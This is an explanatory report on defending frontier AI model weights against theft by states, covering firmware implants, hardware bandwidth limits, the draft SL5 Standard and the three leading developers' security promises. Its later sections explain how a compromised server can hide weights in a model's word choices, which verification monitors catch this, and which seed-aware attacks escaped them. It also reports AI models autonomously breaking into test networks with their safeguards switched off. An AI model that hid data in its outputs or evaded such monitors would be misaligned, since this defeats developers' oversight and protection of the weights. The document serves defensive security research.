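The ratings have three limitations. They count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remain. They assume the victim is an average technology company with basic security (SL1), and a frontier developer should be harder to attack. They are also least certain where they matter most for firmware, because the experts disagreed most about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and about what the strongest attackers can do.

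### The case that cheaper methods are enough

Nine of the 38 vectors get the top score for a standard state operation (OC4). Six of the nine involve neither firmware nor a supplier: unpatched known flaws, newly discovered flaws, social engineering, exposed credentials, gaining further privileges from an initial foothold, and poorly protected extra copies of the weights. Against the company RAND had in mind, a state could try these one after another, and one would very probably work before the state needed an implant.

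These methods are also cheap. RAND cites a phishing service that can defeat common forms of two-step login for $400 a month, and prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single unknown software flaw. An eight-GPU server for testing an implant costs several hundred thousand dollars, not including the cost of developing the implant. An implant that crashes a server might also reveal a tool that took years to build, whereas a failed phishing email reveals very little.

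Known losses of AI technology fit this view. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case, as of early December 2026, of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. In 2024, RAND counted one known leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Both began with people who had legitimate access:

- In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online within about a week.
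- In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

The best-known espionage case in the industry was just as simple and required no hacking. According to US prosecutors, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied hundreds of confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers by pasting the text into a notes app on a work laptop and uploading the result to a personal account. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files did not include model weights.

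A state might prefer to steal algorithmic insights, the research ideas that make models better or cheaper to train, instead of weights. RAND's 2026 study of these insights concludes that they are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. A country with enough computing power could use them to train its own models. An insight may also fit into one document or one employee's memory, so stealing it would not require moving a terabyte out of a data centre.

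As with implants, however, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer may not know about the theft.

### When firmware is worth its cost

The sceptical argument treats firmware as a rival to other methods, but a top-priority operation (OC5) doesn't have to choose. It can bribe an employee, attack a supplier and search for software flaws at the same time. The value of adding firmware then depends on how likely the rest of the operation is to fail:

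added chance of success = *p* × (1 − *q*)

Here *p* is the chance that the firmware method works and *q* is the chance that at least one of the others does, assuming that the two are independent. Suppose firmware has a 20 percent chance and costs $10 million, which is RAND's budget for an entire OC4 operation:

| Chance that another method works, *q* | Added chance from firmware | Value of the weights at which firmware pays for itself |
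|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 points | $500 million |
| 50% | 10 points | $100 million |
| 20% | 16 points | $63 million |

Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million to train. If that is a fair guide to a model's value, firmware implants would be worth adding only against a well-defended developer. But a state might value a model far above its training cost for military reasons.

The independence assumption favours firmware too much. Many implants start from root access on a host, so a developer that prevents ordinary break-ins also prevents those implants. Interception and factory tampering avoid this problem because the attacker can place the implant without breaking into the developer's network. Running several methods at once also raises the risk that the developer discovers one and starts looking for the others.

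The state may already have developed the implant for another target. RAND stresses that leading states build capabilities once and reuse them, so one more operation can cost far less than the original development. Many organisations buy the same models of GPU server, so an agency that had built an implant to spy on a cloud provider could use it against an AI developer at little extra cost.

The other attraction of firmware is lasting access. Stolen weights go out of date when the developer trains a better model, so a state that wants to keep up has to steal again. Suppose a developer finishes two major models a year, and the state attempts one break-in per model with a 50 percent chance of success. Over three years it would get three of the six models on average. An implant that obtains the first model and has an 80 percent chance of surviving from each model to the next would get about 3.7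 on average, without repeated break-ins that might alert the developer.

This advantage shrinks if the developer trains its next model on new hardware, as frontier developers often do, because the implant stays in the old servers. To steal the new model's weights, the attacker would need an implant in equipment that the developer keeps, or would have to infect the new servers too, perhaps through the same supplier.

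Firmware becomes more attractive to a state as developers close other routes. The extreme case is a cluster with no outside network connection, which RAND recommends for SL5 except where the model is in production use. RAND's experts gave OC4 operations only a 20 to 40 percent chance of gaining digital access to such a network, compared with 60 to 80 percent for OC5. Phishing is much less useful against an isolated cluster, but the developer still has to bring in servers and spare parts, any of which could carry an implant.

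Even if the servers are on an isolated network, firmware isn't the obvious choice. RAND cites an ESET survey that identified 17 sets of malware that reached isolated networks over 15 years. All of them used USB devices and are suspected to come from states. One expert told RAND that classified networks that test their own isolation detect about 300 unintended communication events a year. A patient attacker might find one of those easier to exploit than a chip on a motherboard. A firmware implant inside the isolated cluster would still need a way to send the weights out.

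Criminal groups (OC3) would almost never choose firmware. In a standard operation, a state agency would probably try firmware only if it already had a suitable implant or a way into the supply chain. In a top-priority operation against a well-defended developer, the agency would probably include firmware among several methods, most likely to keep access or to get into isolated machines.

### How AI changes the cost

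AI has recently made ordinary network attacks much easier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, ran the simulation. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on its hardest simulation so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

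According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Even if breaking into a real developer's network cost a thousand times more, $50,000 would be well within a criminal group's budget.

The test did not involve firmware, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error gave the models a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The lack of a security team matters most for weight theft, because a developer would hope to notice the intruder or a terabyte of data being transferred. Safeguards would matter less to a state that ran its own model. The AI Security Institute found that models with freely downloadable weights were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in 2025, and that the gap had since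 narrowed. It cautioned that the trend might not hold for the latest advances.

Tests on real products come closer to measuring the skills an implant's developer would need. The security company Irregular gives AI models real software and hardware and asks them to find unknown flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its hard challenges rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Together with Moore's use of AI to find flaws in BMCs, these results suggest that AI is already reducing the effort firmware research takes, but that the hardest targets still need human experts.

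For now, states probably have less need for firmware implants because attackers keep succeeding with simpler network attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models from four companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases through basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Britain's NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

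The effect could reverse as defenders use the same tools. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, on how quickly software makers are now fixing flaws. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in one month. Firmware fixes usually arrive more slowly, as the waits for AMD's updates showed. If AI helps developers fix flaws in ordinary software within days while firmware flaws stay open for months, firmware will become relatively more attractive to attackers.

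AI also increases the reward for theft. A state that obtained the weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could run it without safeguards, as the institute did, and use it to attack other targets.

AI can write code for an implant, but the physical parts of a firmware operation will not get cheaper as quickly, because someone still has to recruit a technician, open a shipping crate or gain influence over a factory. Intelligence services already have people for this work and most criminal groups do not, so cheaper code alone would not give criminals the supply-chain routes that suit firmware best.

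## Protecting weights when some firmware may be compromised

A developer can rarely prove that a cluster contains no firmware implants, but it can design the cluster so that an implant that reads the weights cannot send them out until they have lost most of their value.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The time an attacker needs follows from one division:

time = size of the copy / outgoing rate

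| Outgoing rate | Time to remove one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 800 gigabits per second (one of the DGX B300's GPU network cards) | 10 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second (its BMC port) | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years |

With a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, an attacker who constantly used the full allowance would need nearly four months to steal the weights, which gives the developer that long to notice. A developer that finishes a new model every six months would almost have replaced the stolen one by then.

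The same limit lets through about 25,000 tokens per second, at roughly four bytes per token. That is plenty for a research group, but a popular public service sends out far more. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-terabyte model whose servers send out about a terabyte a day, more than a hundred times what the limit allows. If the limit were raised to allow that traffic, an attacker who replaced every answer with pieces of the weights could finish in a day. Customers would complain long before then, but an attacker who used only 1 percent of the traffic would need 100 days.

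Bandwidth limits therefore work best for a model that its developer has not released or uses mainly in-house. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 Standard with such a developer in mind, one that is close to fully automating AI research and gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

### Limits that an implant cannot change

In 2025 Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth for the computing environments that hold its weights. How well such a limit resists a firmware implant depends on where it is enforced. If software on the host enforces the limit, an implant that controls the host can switch it off. Enforcing the limit on a firewall is safer, but a firewall is also a computer with firmware, and RayInitiator showed that a state-sponsored group can take one over.

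The SL5 Standard therefore requires a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. In the simplest version, the only cable leading out would connect to equipment that physically cannot send data faster than the limit. Even an attacker who controlled every server inside could not exceed it. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to monitor the traffic, but they rely on the hardware limit if the monitoring misses a theft.

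The limit on outgoing data has to stop a thief from taking the weights while still allowing useful work, so it is practical only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output. The SL5 Standard suggests ways to keep that output small. The developer can remove the model's long written reasoning and send out only the answer, or combine many results into a summary. The protected model can also plan an experiment for a less capable model outside to carry out.

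### Ways around a limit

A second network path is the most obvious way around a limit. If the servers' main network is limited to 100 kilobytes per second but their BMCs connect to an ordinary management network, an implant could send a terabyte through one BMC port in 2.2 hours. The limit has to cover every cable that leaves the area, including those for management, for storage, and for monitoring power and cooling equipment.

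An attacker can also steal the weights slowly from several sites at once. If ten sites each hold a full copy and each may send out 100 kilobytes per second, the attacker can take a different tenth from each and finish in under 12 days. The developer therefore has to limit the total outbound rate across all sites that hold a copy.

The attacker may also settle for a smaller copy. Converting a model from one byte per parameter to half a byte halves the transfer time to 58 days, often with little loss of quality. They might accept a greater loss, so the developer should calculate the limit from the smallest copy that would still be useful to a rival.

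An implant could avoid the network by copying the weights to a drive that a recruited technician later removes. One of the B300's boot drives could hold a whole one-terabyte model, and failed drives regularly leave data centres. A developer can prevent this theft by destroying old drives on site.

Implants could also communicate by radio, as the NSA's IRONCHEF did. The SL5 Standard requires shielded racks for the servers that hold the most sensitive weights, because electronic equipment gives off signals that an attacker outside might read.

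Even a perfect bandwidth limit protects only large files. An attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup, would need only the decryption key, which would pass through in under a millisecond. A one-megabyte document describing a new training method would take ten seconds.

A limit on outbound data also doesn't prevent sabotage. An implant that controls the host could corrupt training data, crash a long training run or damage saved copies of the model without sending anything out. Protecting against this requires other measures, such as checking the data and software and keeping backups on machines with different firmware.

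### Detecting weights hidden in a model's answers

A public service has to send answers to its users, and a compromised server can hide weights in them. Suppose the model could continue a sentence equally well with "big" or "large". Malicious code on the server chooses "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice who asked the question can recover the bits from the answer. Because the answer reads normally, filters that look for strange strings or improbable text are easy to evade.

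Rinberg and colleagues instead check each answer by working out what an honest server would have produced. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a starting number called the seed determines all the random choices. A separate, trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose the same tokens. Checking an answer takes less computing than generating it, because a server can typically process existing text 3 to 10 times faster than it can generate new text.

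However, the two servers will not always agree, because GPUs can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which can change the outcome when two tokens are almost tied. An attacker can hide data in these near-ties. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues reduced what an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent of what the traffic could otherwise carry. In their example of a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

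A patient attacker might change so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this by adding up weak evidence from many answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every answer:

new score = old score × (1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*))

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest servers produce such answers, and *λ* controls how strongly the monitor reacts. If *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a normal one halves it. For an honest server with that rate of mismatches, the average multiplier is 1, so the score does not tend to grow.

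The monitor averages seven scores of this kind, each with a different definition of "suspicious", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 1 percent chance of ever triggering an alarm, however long the monitoring continues. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and server software resemble those used to estimate *q*.

The researchers tested the monitor against attackers who did not know the seed and attackers who did. The last column below assumes that the service sends out a terabyte of text a day, at four bytes per token, and that every server takes part in the theft.

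| Attacker | Model tested | Hidden bits per token | Alarm within 250 answers | Time to leak one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the seed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 100% of trials | 9 months |
| Knows the seed | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% | 2.5 years |
| Knows the seed | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% | 4.8 years |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% | 3.4 years |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% | 2.9 years |

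The attacker who knows the seed is the more realistic threat here. A server normally uses the seed to choose its tokens, so an implant that controls the server could probably read it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor did not detect this attacker at any rate tested. But the theft would take nearly three years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

Small secrets are again the exception because even slow leaks can carry them, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or about 30 answers of the length used in the tests.

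The method also depends on an uncompromised verifier, which Rinberg and colleagues propose running on isolated hardware with its own software. If the developer bought the verifying server from the same supplier as the others, one supply-chain attack could put the same implant in all of them. A different make of server would reduce that risk, but it might round numbers differently and cause more harmless mismatches.

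### What the SL5 Standard requires

The SL5 Standard combines these ideas with rules on hardware, suppliers and staff. Version 0.1, from March 2026, adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and new chips, because a developer could not add them quickly in an emergency.

The most sensitive models run in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Training a model, running it and studying its inner workings all take place inside an enclave if they need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must be in a single facility. Enclaves may not connect to one another directly, and any transfer too large for the bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

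Only software that the developer has tested and signed may run inside an enclave. Engineers cannot write and try out code there interactively. Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, such as those involving decryption keys.

Several other rules bear directly on implants:

| Measure | What it involves | Effect on firmware implants |
|---|---|---|
| Signed accelerator firmware | The chip rejects any firmware its manufacturer has not signed, even if the attacker controls the host | Blocks altered firmware, unless the key leaks or the check has a flaw |
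| Signed accelerator code | The chip also checks each program that it runs | Restricts what a compromised host can make it do |
| Sample testing | The developer tests some accelerators before accepting a delivery | Shows whether security features work, but may miss a few altered chips |
| Physical inspection | X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically | Can reveal added parts, but hardly altered code |
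| Supplier rules | Continuous assessment, several suppliers where possible, and contract terms that also bind subcontractors | Makes it harder to corrupt a supplier unnoticed |
| Access rules | At least two people with the highest clearance present, and escorts for everyone else | Makes it harder for a recruited technician to tamper with a server |

Sample testing is much better at catching widespread tampering than a targeted attack. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 accelerators and tests 200 chosen at random. If an attacker has altered 1 percent of them, the chance that at least one altered chip is in the sample is:

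1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

If the attacker has altered only 10 of the 10,000, the chance falls to about 18 percent. Picking an altered one also helps only if the test reveals the change. The SL5 Standard calls for checks that the chip blocks the host from its memory, produces valid attestation and rejects unsigned code, but a dormant implant might pass all of these.

The rules on suppliers are also hard to apply to GPUs, because few companies make suitable ones. With network encryption devices, a developer can buy from two manufacturers and connect the devices in series, as the SL5 Standard requires for links between facilities, so that an implant in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues accept that for some equipment there are too few suppliers to choose from, and ask for other precautions in those cases.

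### Whether the BMC is well covered

The draft's detailed rules on startup firmware apply to AI accelerators, and it does not mention BMCs. For other components, it refers to existing frameworks. One of these, CNSSI 1253, an instruction for US national security systems, calls for startup checks on all components that can run them.

This leaves the BMC poorly covered. A BMC without the necessary hardware doesn't support such a check, so it could be exempt. One with a partial check might satisfy the rule and still be vulnerable, like the Supermicro board whose root of trust checked the bootloader but not the kernel. Thiergart and colleagues also cite the 2014 edition of CNSSI 1253, which came out four years before NIST finalised its guideline on protecting firmware.

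Other parts of the SL5 Standard would make a compromised BMC less dangerous. An implant in the BMC could not contact anyone directly, because the network has no outside connection. Any limit on the enclave's outgoing data should also apply to the management network. Most importantly, with the accelerators the standard requires, an attacker who moved from the BMC into the host would find only encrypted weights.

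The gap matters most until those accelerators exist. A developer that builds an enclave with current GPUs still relies on the host to protect the weights, and the BMC can take over the host in several ways. The next version could close most of the gap by naming the BMC and requiring attestation, a check of all BMC firmware, and a management network on which BMCs cannot reach one another.

### The 2028/2029 target

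The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft, does not expect developers to adopt every measure now. It aims to have the buildings, chips and procedures ready by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts the switch at three to six months and warns that, on the current path, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does.

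Several of the open questions could delay that target:

- Nobody has settled how low the bandwidth limit should be for a given model.
- Long-distance links between facilities may be impossible to secure against the strongest states, even with two encryption devices in series.
- Private background checks may be too weak to find a state's agents.
- Developers would certify their own buildings, and it is unclear how much assurance that provides.

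The answer to the second question could change how developers train models. Some training runs are spread over several distant data centres that constantly exchange corrections to the weights. Such training might become impractical if the centres had to exchange data by courier. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative in which the centres train separately and exchange corrections once a day on physical media.

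### What the leading developers have promised

None of the three leading American developers appears to claim publicly that it can protect its weights from the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The goal is that even thieves backed by top-tier states would gain little help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone, but it plans to fund "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers. The more than 100 security controls it had in 2025 were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

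Even the recommendation falls short of the hardest case, because RAND designed SL4 for standard state operations (OC4), not top-priority ones (OC5).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that this version raises the standard to "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse. That level is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The previous version, from September 2025, had a higher level for the most extreme case. It assigned Security Level 4 to models able to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

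OpenAI's recent documents focus more on controlling what its models do. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is organised around containing models during research, testing and monitoring them inside the company, and preventing misuse after release. These measures address dangers other than a state stealing the weights and running them on its own servers.

Stolen weights would be more dangerous now than before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes the first model the company rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person directing each step. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control.

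| Developer | Stated level of weight security | Does it cover top-tier states? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Existing controls aimed mainly at non-state attackers; research into stronger security | Not promised; SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind | Security Level 2+ for misuse risks; Level 4 for fully automated AI research in the 2025 version | Level 2+ does not; Level 4, if it matches RAND's, would cover most standard state operations |
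| OpenAI | Stronger safeguards for Astra, but no RAND level named | No such claim known |

A developer's actual security may be stronger or weaker than it has publicly promised. The developer may keep its best defences secret so that attackers cannot plan for them, and it may also fail to meet a standard it has published. Outsiders can learn especially little about firmware security, because they cannot tell from a level such as SL4 which components the developer verifies.

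### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI companies now need to slow down enough to handle the risks. Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the company moved the main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision.

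Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models. Amodei said the company might extend the delay if security and safety were not satisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Six weeks is enough time to tighten access to the weights, install overdue BMC updates, check every server's firmware measurements or lower a bandwidth limit, but far too little to obtain accelerators that hide weights from the host. The delay can therefore make firmware attacks harder but cannot bring a cluster to SL5.

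Opinions differ on how much the delay sets Anthropic back. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader commented there that Anthropic might have just finished training other models and could use the time to refine them, in which case it would lose little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls the announcement a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development.

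### Whether companies can reach SL5 without the government

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on model weights, doubts that companies will reach SL5 alone and gives two economic reasons in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or alters its model, so it has too little incentive to prevent this. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that do not.

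Nevo therefore proposes a national programme. It would begin with a study of whether an SL5 data centre is feasible. The government would then fund small prototypes that run models but do not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, as the US Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

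Other parts of the programme would help against firmware attacks sooner:

- Government agencies would map the supply chains for AI hardware, including shipping routes on which someone could tamper with it.
- They would share technology that resists physical tampering, some of which they have so far withheld from industry.
- The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown flaws and physical break-ins, so that developers could fix what they found.

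The last of these would provide something companies cannot buy. Commercial testers know the published firmware attacks, but an OC5 operation may be years ahead of public knowledge, so a developer could pass every commercial test and still not know whether its servers would withstand one.

Thiergart and colleagues start from what private companies can do, and security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to their work. A company could build weight enclaves, limit bandwidth and sign its own software without government help. But in their draft they also identify areas where government help may be necessary. A company cannot examine a job applicant's background as thoroughly as a government can, and the NSA's strongest class of encryption device is available only to the government and its contractors. The two proposals therefore disagree mainly about how much companies should build before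 the government acts, and less about whether it is needed.

Anthropic's position is closer to Nevo's second argument. The company used to promise to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise Anthropic could fall behind, which it believes would be worse for safety. Critics can reply that every company can make the same argument, so none would improve security first. The November delay shows that Anthropic will accept some burdens alone, though far smaller ones than SL5 would involve.

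Government ownership would give a developer's own government physical access to the servers, which is a drawback if the developer also wants to keep its weights from that government. A developer might accept this for a model with military importance but not for an ordinary commercial one.

### What it would cost in research speed

The SL5 Standard would slow research that relies on short experiments far more than research that relies on long ones. Suppose an experiment inside an enclave takes four days, and testing and signing the code adds one day. A team that runs its experiments one after another would complete 20 percent fewer each year. If the experiment takes four hours, the same one-day wait would make each cycle seven times as long.

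Thiergart and colleagues would limit this delay by keeping most experiments out of the enclaves. AI models could write and run research code in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network, without full human review of every program. The delay would mostly affect work on the protected model itself, including interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model and often involves trying many small changes to the code.

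A rough comparison shows when a slowdown would be worth it. If security measures reduce research speed by 10 percent, a developer ends the year about 1.2 months behind where it would have been. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose that a theft would wipe out the whole lead:

| Lead over the thief | Reduction in the yearly chance of theft needed to justify the slowdown |
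|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 percentage points |
| 12 months | 10 percentage points |

These figures understate the benefit if a stolen model could also help the thief carry out cyberattacks. They also leave out domestic competitors, which would gain 1.2 months on the slower developer whether or not anyone tried to steal its weights. A company concerned mainly with those competitors will therefore choose less security than a government worried about foreign states.

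Rules that apply to every developer would remove much of that disadvantage. Nevo notes that the government could require or reward stronger security once the tools exist. According to Johnson, Amodei favours legislation that would stop developers from training and releasing new models until they have suitable safeguards, because it would give companies a reason to develop those safeguards sooner.
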